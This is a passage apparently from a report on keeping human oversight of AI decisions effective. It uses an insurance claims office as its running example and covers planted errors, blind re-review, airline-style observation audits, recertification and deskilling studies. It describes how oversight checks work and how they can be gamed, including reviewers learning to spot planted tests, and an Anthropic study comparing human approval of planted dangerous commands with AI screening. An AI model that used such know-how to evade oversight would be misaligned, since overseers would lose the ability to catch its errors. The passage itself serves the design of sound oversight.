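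Airport data suggest even more caution about ranking people. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication, took about 100 projected items per screener, as long as the average score stayed below 90%. For decisions with consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 items. A reliability of 0.9 took 481. Screeners saw about 345 items every six months, but a claims reviewer who sees five planted errors a month would need 20 months to reach 100 and eight years to reach 481. If reviewers differ as much as screeners do, scores based on five planted errors would have a reliability of only about 0.1 by Buser and colleagues' formula, so chance would account for around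 nine-tenths of the differences in a monthly ranking.

The pooled figure also helps to settle whether a lower override rate is good news, because it fills in the detection rate d in the override equation. With f again as the rate of needless overrides, the AI's error rate is:

e = (override rate − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the override rate is 4.32%, and a separate check has put f at 2%. If reviewers still catch 60% of the planted errors, the AI's error rate is 0.0232 / 0.58, or 4%, so the AI has improved. If they catch 25.2%, its error rate is 0.0232 / 0.232, or 10%, so it has not improved. With only 100 planted errors, the second estimate is rough and could range from about 7% to 16% by chance alone, but that range still rules out an improvement to 4%.

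### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic planted one error per person to compare human approval of Claude Code's commands with the AI screening in auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a study environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

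The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers caught six that auto mode would have let through. It is unclear how well the testers' rate reflects ordinary work, because they had no code of their own to lose, which could make them careless, but knew they were being evaluated, which could make them more careful.

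Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after they had answered 50 or more requests. The drop could reflect fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. People who get through 50 requests in a session may tend to approve quickly by temperament. Suppose careful testers catch 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 4%, no matter how late in the session. If careful testers made up 80% of those tested early and 6% of those tested late, the rates would be about 17% and 5% without anyone's attention having changed.

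Sorting that strong seems unlikely, and fatigue or habit probably explains much of the difference. To show this, Anthropic would have needed to plant several commands per person, at different points in the session. The drawback is that a tester who has been shown one planted command will be looking for the next. A claims office that plants errors all year can't avoid this, so its results measure how well people check when they know that some of their claims are tests.

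### An AI for heart sounds that failed by degrees

A reviewer may catch individual mistakes and still not realize that the system as a whole is failing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that they were told was 96% accurate. The researchers had written the AI's recommendations themselves, and made them correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

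The physicians' own accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

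Half of the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to protect them from the AI's errors, but it didn't. The AI was wrong on every recording in the last block, so the share of correct answers there is also the share of AI errors the physicians caught. Those who classified the sounds first caught 52%, about chance, while the others caught 65%. The first group's initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the earlier ones, but the physicians gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's recommendations. Their confidence in their own answers had dropped faster than their trust in the system, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they had begun to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

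The trial has limits. The collapse took 40 recordings, whereas a real system might get worse slowly or fluctuate, and the physicians had no patient in front of them. The mismatched pictures also make it hard to isolate the effect of the 0% reliability. Still, the result counts against the popular remedy of hiding the recommendation until a reviewer has decided. In the claims office, this may do little to stop the reviewer from then deferring to the AI. Hiding the recommendation is still useful for measurement, because software that compared the physicians' first answers with the AI's would have shown growing disagreement between them. An analyst could have seen the failure in those records while most of the physicians were still unaware of it.

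### Paying for vigilance when errors are rare

The Wharton researchers Bastani and Cachon treat carelessness as a reasonable response to the reviewer's pay rather than a weakness of attention. Suppose that checking a file properly takes an insurer's claims reviewer £2 worth of effort and always reveals any error. The insurer can't see effort, so it pays for each correct decision. If the AI is wrong on 2% of claims, checking raises the chance of a correct decision from 98% to 100%. A reviewer who cares only about money will check if 2% of the payment is worth at least £2, so the payment must be at least £100. If the insurer pays £100 on each of its 10,000 claims a month, it spends £1 million to obtain £20,000 worth of effort. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, the payment rises to £400 per claim and the monthly bill to £4 million.

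No insurer would pay that. Wharton lists alternatives a rational manager might choose, such as dropping human review and accepting occasional failures, or even using a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

Yin and colleagues prove that more sophisticated pay schemes have the same problem if they reward only accuracy. A fixed payment per correct decision must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated rules may let the payment grow more slowly, but it still has no upper limit as p approaches zero. The proof also covers random spot checks of real cases. If an inspector rechecks a random 5% of claims, the AI will have been right about nearly all of them, so a reviewer who never opened the files will pass.

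Planted errors solve this in principle. Let ρ be the share of cases that are plants and b the bonus for catching one. Yin and colleagues show that a reviewer will choose the level of effort e at which

ρ · μ(b) · q′(e) = c′(e)

Here μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to the reviewer, q′(e) is how much a little more effort improves the chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is the cost of that extra effort. The equation does not include the AI's error rate. In the claims office, where 1% of cases are plants, a bonus of £200 per catch makes checking any file worth £2 on average. The insurer pays at most £20,000 a month in bonuses, however good the AI becomes. Plants make the AI seem less reliable to the reviewer, which is the effect the manager wanted from choosing a worse system, but they do not make any patient's decision worse.

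A reviewer who overrides every recommendation would catch every planted error and earn the full bonus. To prevent this, the office should also insert settled claims with correct recommendations and deduct from the bonus for each needless override. Airports can do the same where their system inserts complete images of bags, including some without a weapon.

The theory assumes that reviewers calculate how much effort to make. Yin and colleagues tested it on survey and protein data, but with simulated workers whose effort followed the formula. Real people don't always respond that way, and the automation bias that Parasuraman and Manzey described is probably not just a choice to save effort. A bonus also can't restore skill a reviewer has lost.

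Some evidence suggests that planted errors help even when nobody is paid for catching them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones, and pointed out the T after each answer, students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In later experiments, the benefit came mainly from a belief that targets were more common. It didn't depend on feedback, although feedback improved results further.

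Becker and colleagues also found that when students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often and showed little sign of improvement on a letter that was never planted. Claims reviewers who keep seeing planted misreadings of policy exclusions may likewise get better at catching those errors but no better at spotting a wrong diagnosis code. The study also planted targets at a high rate, with the extra displays raising the share that contained a target from 10% to 25%. In an office whose AI has a 2% error rate, 100 planted errors a month would raise the apparent error rate only to about 3%.

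### Plants that reviewers can recognize

Planted errors measure vigilance only if people have to check the case to find them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible fault or an implausible scene. In some, the projected weapon appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The faults were much more common when the system had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray than into a bag.

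Two-thirds of the images still looked realistic, and Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the method serves its purpose. They also see a security risk if screeners start to look for signs that an image was projected instead of looking for weapons. In a claims office, the signs of a planted error might be a treatment date from three years ago or a patient with no earlier claims. Twenty colleagues who eat lunch together would soon share these signs. Scores would then rise while real errors went through, and a manager would see no reason for concern.

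The office can guard against this by building a large stock of plants in January, dividing it at random into monthly sets, and never using a set twice. The December plants will then be about as hard as the January ones, and nobody will have seen them. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy plants with harder ones when scores approach 90%. This helps the test keep distinguishing between reviewers, but later scores can no longer be compared with January's, so an office that does it should keep some of the original stock in use. The office should also have someone recheck a sample of real claims without seeing the earlier decisions. If reviewers catch 80% of plants but only 45% of the real errors in that sample, they have probably learned to recognize the plants.

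### Telling staff about the tests

Planted errors deceive reviewers for at least a few minutes, but the practice itself need not be secret. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied knew that it used projected images to monitor their performance. A claims office can likewise announce how many errors it plants, what it records and who sees the results, without revealing which errors are planted.

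Telling reviewers about the planted errors makes the measurement somewhat less accurate. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. But a secret programme would lose much of its value as an incentive, because reviewers won't check more carefully for plants they have never heard of. The calculation by Yin and colleagues assumes that reviewers know the share of plants and the bonus. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when the software reveals each plant after the decision, and withholding that feedback would prevent reviewers from learning from it.

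Staff have reason to worry about how managers will use the results. Under the monthly rule, which flags anyone with one catch or fewer, an honest and careful reviewer could expect a flag about once a year. If each flag led to a warning letter, reviewers would be right to regard the plants as a trap. The office would do better to use monthly results only for feedback and to base any conversation or retraining on the six-month figure.

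### What a missed plant proves about a person

A single missed planted error proves that a named reviewer accepted a specific wrong recommendation on a given day. It is weak evidence of how that person generally works, because even a sound reviewer in this example misses four in ten. The monthly flag is also weak evidence. If four of the 20 reviewers have drifted, the rule will flag, on average, 2.5 of those four and 1.4 of the other 16, so more than a third of the people flagged will be checking as well as they ever did.

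A missed plant also doesn't show why the reviewer missed it. The log can help. A reviewer who never opened the doctor's notes has probably stopped looking, while one who spent nine minutes on them and still accepted the denial may no longer know what to look for. Or the reviewer may have had 40 claims that day because two colleagues were ill. If most of the office misses the same plants, the workload or the screen design is a likelier cause than 20 careless reviewers. Reprimanding all 20 would create a moral crumple zone, in which people take the blame for a fault in the system around them.

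A missed plant can give someone notice that checking has slipped, but it harms no patient, so an investigator can't trace a later harm to it. A reviewer who has been shown their own misses every month since March can no longer say they believed they were checking properly, although they may have had no power over the number of claims in their queue, which the director controls. The 55% in the report of 3 September could come from 100 plants in August, of which reviewers caught 55. Allowing for chance, the true rate would be between about 45% and 65%, far below January's 80%, and no improvement in the AI could explain the fall. A director who had hoped that the lower override rate reflected a better AI would have to give up that explanation on the day they read the figure.

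## Auditing how oversight is actually done

Planted errors test reviewers on mistakes that the office made up. To learn how reviewers handled real claims, the office needs a drift audit, in which people other than the reviewers examine how far the checking has moved from the required standard. Auditors can decide old claims again, watch reviewers at work, or compare the written procedure with what people do.

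### Blind re-review of past acceptances

In a blind re-review, an auditor decides old claims again without knowing what the AI recommended or what the reviewer did. The claims office could run one like this:

1. The software draws 300 accepted recommendations at random from last month's log and mixes in 100 overridden ones.
2. It hides the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and anything that reached the file later, such as an appeal.
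3. An auditor who knows the policies reads each file in full and decides whether the insurer should pay.
4. Where the auditor disagrees with an accepted recommendation, a second auditor settles who was right.
5. The office corrects every wrong decision, since these claims belong to real patients.

The audit uses a second auditor because auditors also make mistakes. An auditor who wrongly objected to 2% of the sound acceptances would produce about six false findings among the 300.

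In the earlier example of an AI that was wrong on 10% of claims, either a better AI or worse reviewers could explain why the override rate fell from 7.8% to 4.32%. The two explanations predict very different results from a re-review:

| | Missed errors per 10,000 claims | Accepted recommendations | Share of acceptances that are wrong | Expected in a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 9,220 | 4.3% | 13 |
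| AI improves | 160 | 9,568 | 1.7% | 5 |
| Reviewers get worse | 748 | 9,568 | 7.8% | 23 |

Chance can easily move these counts by four or five, but 5 and 23 are far enough apart to tell the two explanations apart. If the office treats 13 or more missed errors as a sign of drift, it will choose the wrong explanation less than 1% of the time. Checking the 300 acceptances takes an auditor 50 hours at ten minutes a file.

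The office can use the 100 overridden claims to estimate the share of real errors that reviewers catch. If the reviewers have got worse, the auditor should find that about 58 of the 100 overrides were right. At that rate, reviewers caught about 252 errors through the month's 432 overrides and missed 748, a detection rate of 25%.

Re-review takes much more time when errors are rare. If the AI is wrong on 2% of claims, a sample of 300 accepted claims would contain about one missed error when reviewers catch 80% of errors and about four when they catch 40%. Chance alone could produce that difference. A sample of 1,500 would contain about 6 or 18 missed errors, but reading it would take 250 hours.

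If the office has kept its files, an auditor can also re-review past work, sampling January, April, July and October at the same time. With the less accurate AI and a steady decline in checking, those samples should contain about 13, 16, 19 and 22 missed errors. These counts are too rough to show which month the decline began, but the reviewers can't have checked more carefully because of the audit, since they had already done the work.

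### When the auditor also relies on AI

These figures assume that the auditor finds every missed error. Suppose the auditor sees the AI's recommendations and trusts them as much as the reviewers do, and so also catches only 25% of errors. The auditor would then find about 6 of the 23, almost exactly the number a careful auditor would find if the AI had improved, and the office would conclude that nothing was wrong. In practice the auditor might find even fewer, since errors that one reader missed are probably harder to catch than average.

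In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to look for failures in a shopping chatbot, for 12 minutes with AI assistance and 12 without. One AI agent suggested ways to provoke a failure, a second judged whether one had occurred, and a third drafted the report. The assistance raised the students' average success rate at provoking failures from 4.0% to 14.2%.

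The second agent seems to have made the students less careful judges. It flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, although the researchers counted only 51 attempts as successful. Students recorded the same type of failure as the agent in 264 of the 275. They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. The students had 12 minutes and were not professional auditors, and the agent was sometimes right. Still, the claims office would be wise to let an AI suggest extra files for auditors to read, but not to use it for the random sample.

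Having a second AI check the first doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI in public services, acknowledges that its test configurations came from one model family, so their agreement "is not independent evidence". Similarly, if the insurer rechecks old claims with a newer version of the same system, both versions may misread the same policy exclusion.

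### Watching people at work

A re-review reveals what reviewers missed but not why. To learn why, someone has to watch them work, as airlines do in the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) traces the method to 1994, when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots used their training on ordinary flights. The airline already had simulator sessions and check flights, but pilots tend to follow procedures when they know an examiner is assessing them.

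FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), a circular from the US aviation regulator, explains how an airline can run one:

1. Managers and the pilots' association promise in a joint letter that nobody will use the observations to discipline a pilot.
2. The airline chooses observers, mostly its own pilots, and trains them for two or three days.
3. An observer asks the crew's permission, sits in the spare cockpit seat on a scheduled flight, and afterwards writes an account that omits names, dates and flight numbers. The airline collects at least 50 observations for each type of aircraft, ideally within three months.
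4. A panel compares the recorded errors with the airline's manuals and deletes any that broke no actual rule.
5. Analysts report the results for the whole airline or fleet, and the airline sets targets and repeats the audit three years later.

*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports results from more than 20,000 such observations at over 70 airlines, presented by the head of the company that helps airlines run the audits. Crews intentionally departed from procedure at least once on 49% of flights. They made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors on flights without an intentional departure, compared with 7.5 on flights with two or more intentional departures. Part of this difference may come from how observers classified errors. They couldn't ask pilots what they intended, so they counted an omission as intentional if the crew kept repeating it, and careless crews repeat more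 omissions.

About 4% of the flights had an unstable approach, meaning the aircraft was too fast, too slow or off its path shortly before landing. Crews abandoned only 3% of these approaches, while 87% ended in an uneventful landing. Pilots who continue an unstable approach therefore usually see nothing bad happen, so the deviation comes to seem normal.

The observations also cover how well pilots monitor the aircraft and each other. Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) reports that observers rated about 22% of crews poor or marginal at monitoring. The weakest crews mismanaged three times as many errors as crews rated good or outstanding, though fatigue or a heavy workload could explain both the weak monitoring and the mismanaged errors. Researchers at Cranfield University tried the same method in aircraft maintenance. According to the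 Flight Safety Foundation, they recorded errors in 86% of observations at a British facility, and in 34% the errors led to an unwanted result, mostly that nobody had checked parts of an aircraft for damage.

In the claims office, an observer could spend half a day beside each reviewer, which would cover about 240 claims. The observer might find that the doctor's notes take 40 seconds to load, or that reviewers don't believe they are allowed to delay a payment. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but no longer provide it. It recommends checking whether reviewers have the time, evidence and authority to judge independently, and whether they were able to change outcomes.

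Reviewers may work more carefully when someone is sitting beside them. The office can check this by comparing log entries from the observed half-day with those from the weeks before. If a reviewer's average review time rises from two minutes to nine, the observer hasn't seen normal work. But if the reviewer also catches most of the errors during that half-day, the observer has learned that the reviewer knows how to find them and that the problem is attention.

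### The written procedure and the actual work

An auditor can also compare the written procedure, line by line, with what people actually do. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman observed 60 airline flights and recorded every departure from the manuals he could see, however small. He counted 899, including 391 lapses in monitoring, such as a missing callout or an unchecked setting. Pilots caught or discussed 18% of all the departures but only 6% of the monitoring lapses. When one pilot skipped a required verification, the other caught it in only 1 of 113 cases. A supervisor in the claims office would probably find skipped checks just as hard to notice, since the decision usually looks the same without them.

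Most of the 899 departures did no harm. Dismukes and Berman examined the consequences on about half of the flights, and 89% of the departures on those flights did nothing worse than slightly weaken a safeguard. They avoided the word "error" because some departures may have been appropriate. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an account of how organizations drift towards accidents, describes such departures as a gap between work as imagined and work as done.

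The same account also cites the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's objection that departures from procedure come before safe outcomes as often as they come before accidents. People sometimes depart from a rule because following it would be unsafe or pointless.

An auditor therefore has to find out whether each gap matters. The FAA suggests looking first at how common it is. If 5% of crews miss a callout, the problem may be with those crews, but if 50% miss it, the problem is probably with the procedure. Suppose most reviewers in the claims office skip the doctor's notes on both dental check-ups and cancer claims. If a re-review finds no extra errors among the dental claims, the office can stop requiring reviewers to read the notes for those claims. If it finds many among the cancer claims, the office has to make sure reviewers read the notes again. Someone should sign either decision, because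 rewriting a procedure to match current practice can hide drift, just as resetting a baseline can.

Leaving the unused rule in place also does harm. The Flight Safety Foundation warns in its guide that keeping procedures that pilots routinely ignore promotes normalization of deviance across the whole operation.

### Who answers for an anonymous finding

Lapses recorded in a LOSA can't be traced to individual pilots. By 2003, after more than 2,200 flights, LOSA's developers knew of no pilot whom an airline had disciplined over an observation. This protection is meant to keep crews from behaving differently in front of the observer, but it also prevents an investigator from using the audit after a crash to show that a particular captain habitually skipped checklists.

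The managers who receive the results have no such protection. Klinect and colleagues compare the audit to a cholesterol test, after which the patient may choose to do nothing, but "is responsible for change". An audit can thus give managers notice while keeping pilots anonymous, as long as someone records which managers received the results.

The FAA's own example leaves this out. In it, an imaginary airline learns that 16% of its flights have an unstable approach, sets a target of 8% and forms a committee. Three years later the rate is 12%. The airline counts this as a success and recommits to 8%. Nobody has to explain why it achieved only half of the planned reduction, and an investigator could trace responsibility only to the committee, not to a particular person.

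To turn a finding into a decision point, the claims office needs to name a recipient, set a deadline and record the response. The report of 3 September could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Reviewers catch 55% of errors, down from 80% in January | What the recipient knew |
| Recipient | The claims director | Who had the authority to act |
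| Received | 3 September | When that person had notice |
| Response due | 17 September | When silence became a failure to act |
| Response | Act, accept the risk or dispute the finding, with reasons | What the recipient chose |
| Test for closing | Reviewers catch at least 75 of 100 new planted errors by 30 November | Whether the response worked |

Each audit finding should go to one person. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight documentation template to AI-assisted hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two designated overseers. The director who receives the finding must be free to dispute it or accept the risk it identifies. A refusal with reasons is still a decision, and an investigator can later judge whether the reasons were good.

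### Findings closed on paper

An office can close every audit finding on time without fixing the underlying problem. Suppose auditors report in March that reviewers aren't opening the doctor's notes. The manager emails a reminder and closes the finding. In June the auditors report the same problem, and the manager books a training course and closes the finding again. In September they report it a third time, but the director's monthly summary has never shown an overdue finding. The manager had little reason to expect the reminder or the course to work, given the evidence that neither instructions nor training prevents automation bias.

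This can happen even when managers aren't cynical. Werfelman reported that airlines often hand audit results to departments that are "always fighting the latest crisis", where a finding about what might go wrong doesn't seem urgent. The proposed remedy was an independent review board, made up mainly of working pilots, that would take problems and solutions to management.

A fix can also improve the figure that auditors look at without improving the checking. The FAA circular asks whether crews who use checklists more often also detect more errors, or whether the change is "simply cosmetic". In the claims office, the share of files in which reviewers open the doctor's notes might rise from 30% to 95% while the detection rate stays at 55%, because reviewers click on the notes and close them again.

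Closing a finding without evidence that the problem was fixed also makes responsibility harder to trace upwards. A director who sees "closed" may reasonably believe it was, so the manager who closed the finding is more to blame. The office can prevent this by requiring a new measurement before a finding is closed and by having the auditor close it. A repeated finding should go to the next level of management with the earlier responses attached, so that a director who receives it for the third time can't treat it as new.

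### Independence and timing

Auditors need to understand the work they judge and be independent of the people who do it. LOSA mostly uses the airline's own pilots and adds 10–20% from outside, because staff can become "blind" to familiar problems. The claims office could pair its own senior reviewers with someone from another insurer. Whoever does the audit, the director should not be able to choose the sample, edit the findings or postpone the next audit.

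Research on AI audits is often vague about who conducts them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 papers on audits of how AI systems work with their surroundings. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and most of those didn't give the auditor's position or qualifications. About two-thirds described several roles sharing the work, which left it unclear who led the audit and who was responsible for the result.

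Audits also have to be frequent enough to keep up with the drift. A full LOSA takes 6 to 12 months from planning to report, and the three-year interval gives an airline time to make changes and see their effect. That schedule would be far too slow for the claims office, where checking declines within a year. If the detection rate falls evenly from 80% to 40% between January and December, reviewers miss about 480 more errors than they would have at January's rate. Reviewers would have missed about 110 of these before an audit at the end of June, and all of them before an audit at the end of December.

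The FAA also advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident before observing flights, because pilots will be too alert for observers to see normal flying. The claims office can't wait a year after the cancer denial, but it can immediately re-review claims from before the denial.

### Draft standards and missing evidence

Official guidance on human oversight of AI is recent. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a draft international standard, was open for public comment until 16 February 2026. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the British version of a draft European standard, followed on 30 July. The scope in CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists terminology, requirements and guidance, mainly for organizations that put AI systems on the market or into service, but doesn't mention auditing how reviewers work. The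 template from Gaube and colleagues, meant for auditors among others, covers who has authority, how often they monitor and how they record their reasons. An auditor can use it to find flaws in the design of oversight, but needs a re-review or observation to learn whether people follow that design.

There is little evidence that such audits improve oversight of AI. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 papers and found that only four assessed oversight, which the review defined as whether someone has clear authority and uses it. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed an audit instead of applying an existing one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly describes research on oversight as mostly theory or artificial tasks, with work on real settings only beginning.

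Some evidence from aviation suggests that these audits can help. After its first full audit in 1996, Continental Airlines trained every pilot in managing errors and made other changes. Its second audit, in 2000, found 70% fewer approaches that broke the airline's criteria. But that account comes from the airline's own training manager and includes no comparison with an airline that hadn't run an audit. An insurer with several claims offices could run a better test by auditing half of them every quarter, planting the same errors at every office, and comparing detection rates after a year.

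## Periodic recertification of people and of oversight arrangements

Under periodic recertification, the authorization of a reviewer or a whole oversight arrangement expires on a set date unless someone renews it. Without an expiry date, an auditor can report that reviewers no longer open the files, and the AI will go on recommending decisions even if nobody responds.

Renewing a person's authorization is different from renewing the oversight arrangement. Reviewer 14's certificate would cover individual skills, such as deciding a cancer claim correctly and noticing when the AI is wrong. The arrangement's certificate would cover this version of the AI, these types of claim, 20 reviewers and 24 claims per reviewer per day. If the insurer halved the team, each remaining reviewer would have 48 claims a day, which at ten minutes each would fill eight hours without a break. All ten might still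 pass every skill test but not have time to check the claims properly.

The office's procedure, which the director signed in January, had no end date, so checking could get worse for eleven months without anyone having to make a decision. If the authorization had expired on 30 June, the director would have had to sign a renewal, change the terms or stop using the AI. If nobody had signed and the AI had stayed in use, an investigator could have asked who was running it without permission from 1 July.

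The date has this effect only if the software enforces it, for example by hiding all recommendations until someone renews. The office also needs a workable way to decide claims without the AI, or the director will sign the renewal regardless of the figures. Deciding every claim this way, at ten minutes each, would take as long as review did in January, which is feasible unless the insurer has since reassigned the hours saved.

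### Nuclear operators and airline pilots

US nuclear reactor operators work under one of the most detailed renewal regimes. Under the federal regulations published in the eCFR, an operator's licence lasts six years and covers only one facility. During that time, the operator must complete consecutive training programmes of no more than 24 months each and pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test.

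Much of the training covers failures that an operator may never meet at work, which directly addresses Bainbridge's irony. Every year, operators practise for events such as a loss of coolant or of electrical power, usually on a simulator. Every two years they add others, including a malfunction of an automatic control system. Operators must also know about changes to the plant's design and procedures. If someone fails, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may require more training, and evidence of it, before that person returns to duty. The employer must keep the examination papers, the operator's answers and the test results until the licence is renewed, so an investigator can see what the operator got wrong as well as the final result.

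An operator must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours, including a full tour of the plant, and a representative of the employer must certify this. Such a minimum prevents long absences but doesn't guarantee practice. A claims reviewer who accepts 500 AI recommendations a month without reading them would meet a minimum number of claims, so the office should count only claims that the reviewer decided without the AI's advice.

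Nuclear reactor operators in the United States once had to pass an examination run by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) itself during each six-year licence. The NRC dropped this requirement in a rule published in the Federal Register (1994). Employers now do most of the testing, although they have an interest in their operators passing. The NRC still approves the programme, and can ask for copies of the tests or run its own.

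Airlines also test their pilots in simulators and on check flights. The World Economic Forum points out that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot, and argues that people who work with AI need similar practice and that their institutions should require it. A check flight can show that a pilot has the skill to fly the aircraft by hand. It reveals much less about how carefully the pilot monitors the autopilot on routine flights, so some airlines also observe those flights.

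### Britain's annual certificate

Since 2016, British financial firms have had to certify certain staff every year. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that the requirement covers people below senior management whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers. The firm assesses whether each person is "fit and proper" for the role and issues a certificate.

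The government now intends to remove the requirement from the statute. Most respondents to its consultation agreed. Large firms said that thousands of assessments a year took up the time of managers and compliance staff, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority defended it, saying it reinforces individual accountability below the top level. The government's response does not include the number of people firms refused to certify, a figure that would help show whether the formality was harmless.

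Firms already have more freedom in how they certify. In April 2026 the financial regulators removed overlapping certifications, which cuts the number of certified roles by about 15%, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2026). Firms may also make certification part of the annual appraisal and do a lighter assessment if nothing has changed since the previous year, according to the law firm CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead*.

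At every renewal, the claims office should compare current checking with the original standard, in this case January's 80%, rather than copy the lighter exercise. When drift is gradual, nothing in particular changes from one renewal to the next, and whoever fills in the form would truthfully report that each time.

On 22 October the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, as EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reported. Together with other changes, this would save firms an estimated £229.9 million a year. Firms would still have to check that staff are competent and suitable. The FCA acknowledges that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. It expects to introduce the changes in the second half of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary bill. The Lloyd's Market Association,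 which represents insurers, wants them sooner, according to Recamara's *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (2026).

If the respondents who called the certificate a formality are right, it recorded a name and a date every year but seldom revealed a problem. This is a stronger reason to require a real test before anyone signs than to abolish the signature, because without the signature fewer people would have to vouch for a colleague's competence.

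### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence that working with AI can weaken people's unaided performance comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They switched it on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

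Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. This is a drop of six percentage points, though the true drop could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. The drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

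The days with AI were chosen at random, but the study compared two periods, so the randomization doesn't rule out other causes. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped test the second explanation.

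Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. If AI helps, as most trials have found, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI looked helpful in some trials partly because doctors had become worse at working without it. Their data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

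A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in doctors' detection of polyps after they stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients, and these doctors had also gained more than a year of practice in the meantime.

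Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Norwegian result offers limited reassurance, however, because its margin of error for experienced doctors would allow a fall to about 23%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and called it an early signal. This evidence justifies testing people, but not assuming that reviewers lose their skill within three months.

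### Should reviewers take the test without the AI?

An unaided test, in which the software hides its recommendation, can show whether a reviewer has lost skill or attention. If reviewer 14 misses planted errors but decides unaided claims correctly, more training in policy exclusions is unlikely to help. If they also get the unaided claims wrong, closer attention won't be enough. The test also shows whether the office could manage without the AI, and whether people hired since the AI was introduced ever learned the work. Mitchell and colleagues consider solid knowledge of the task necessary for stepping in when automation fails.

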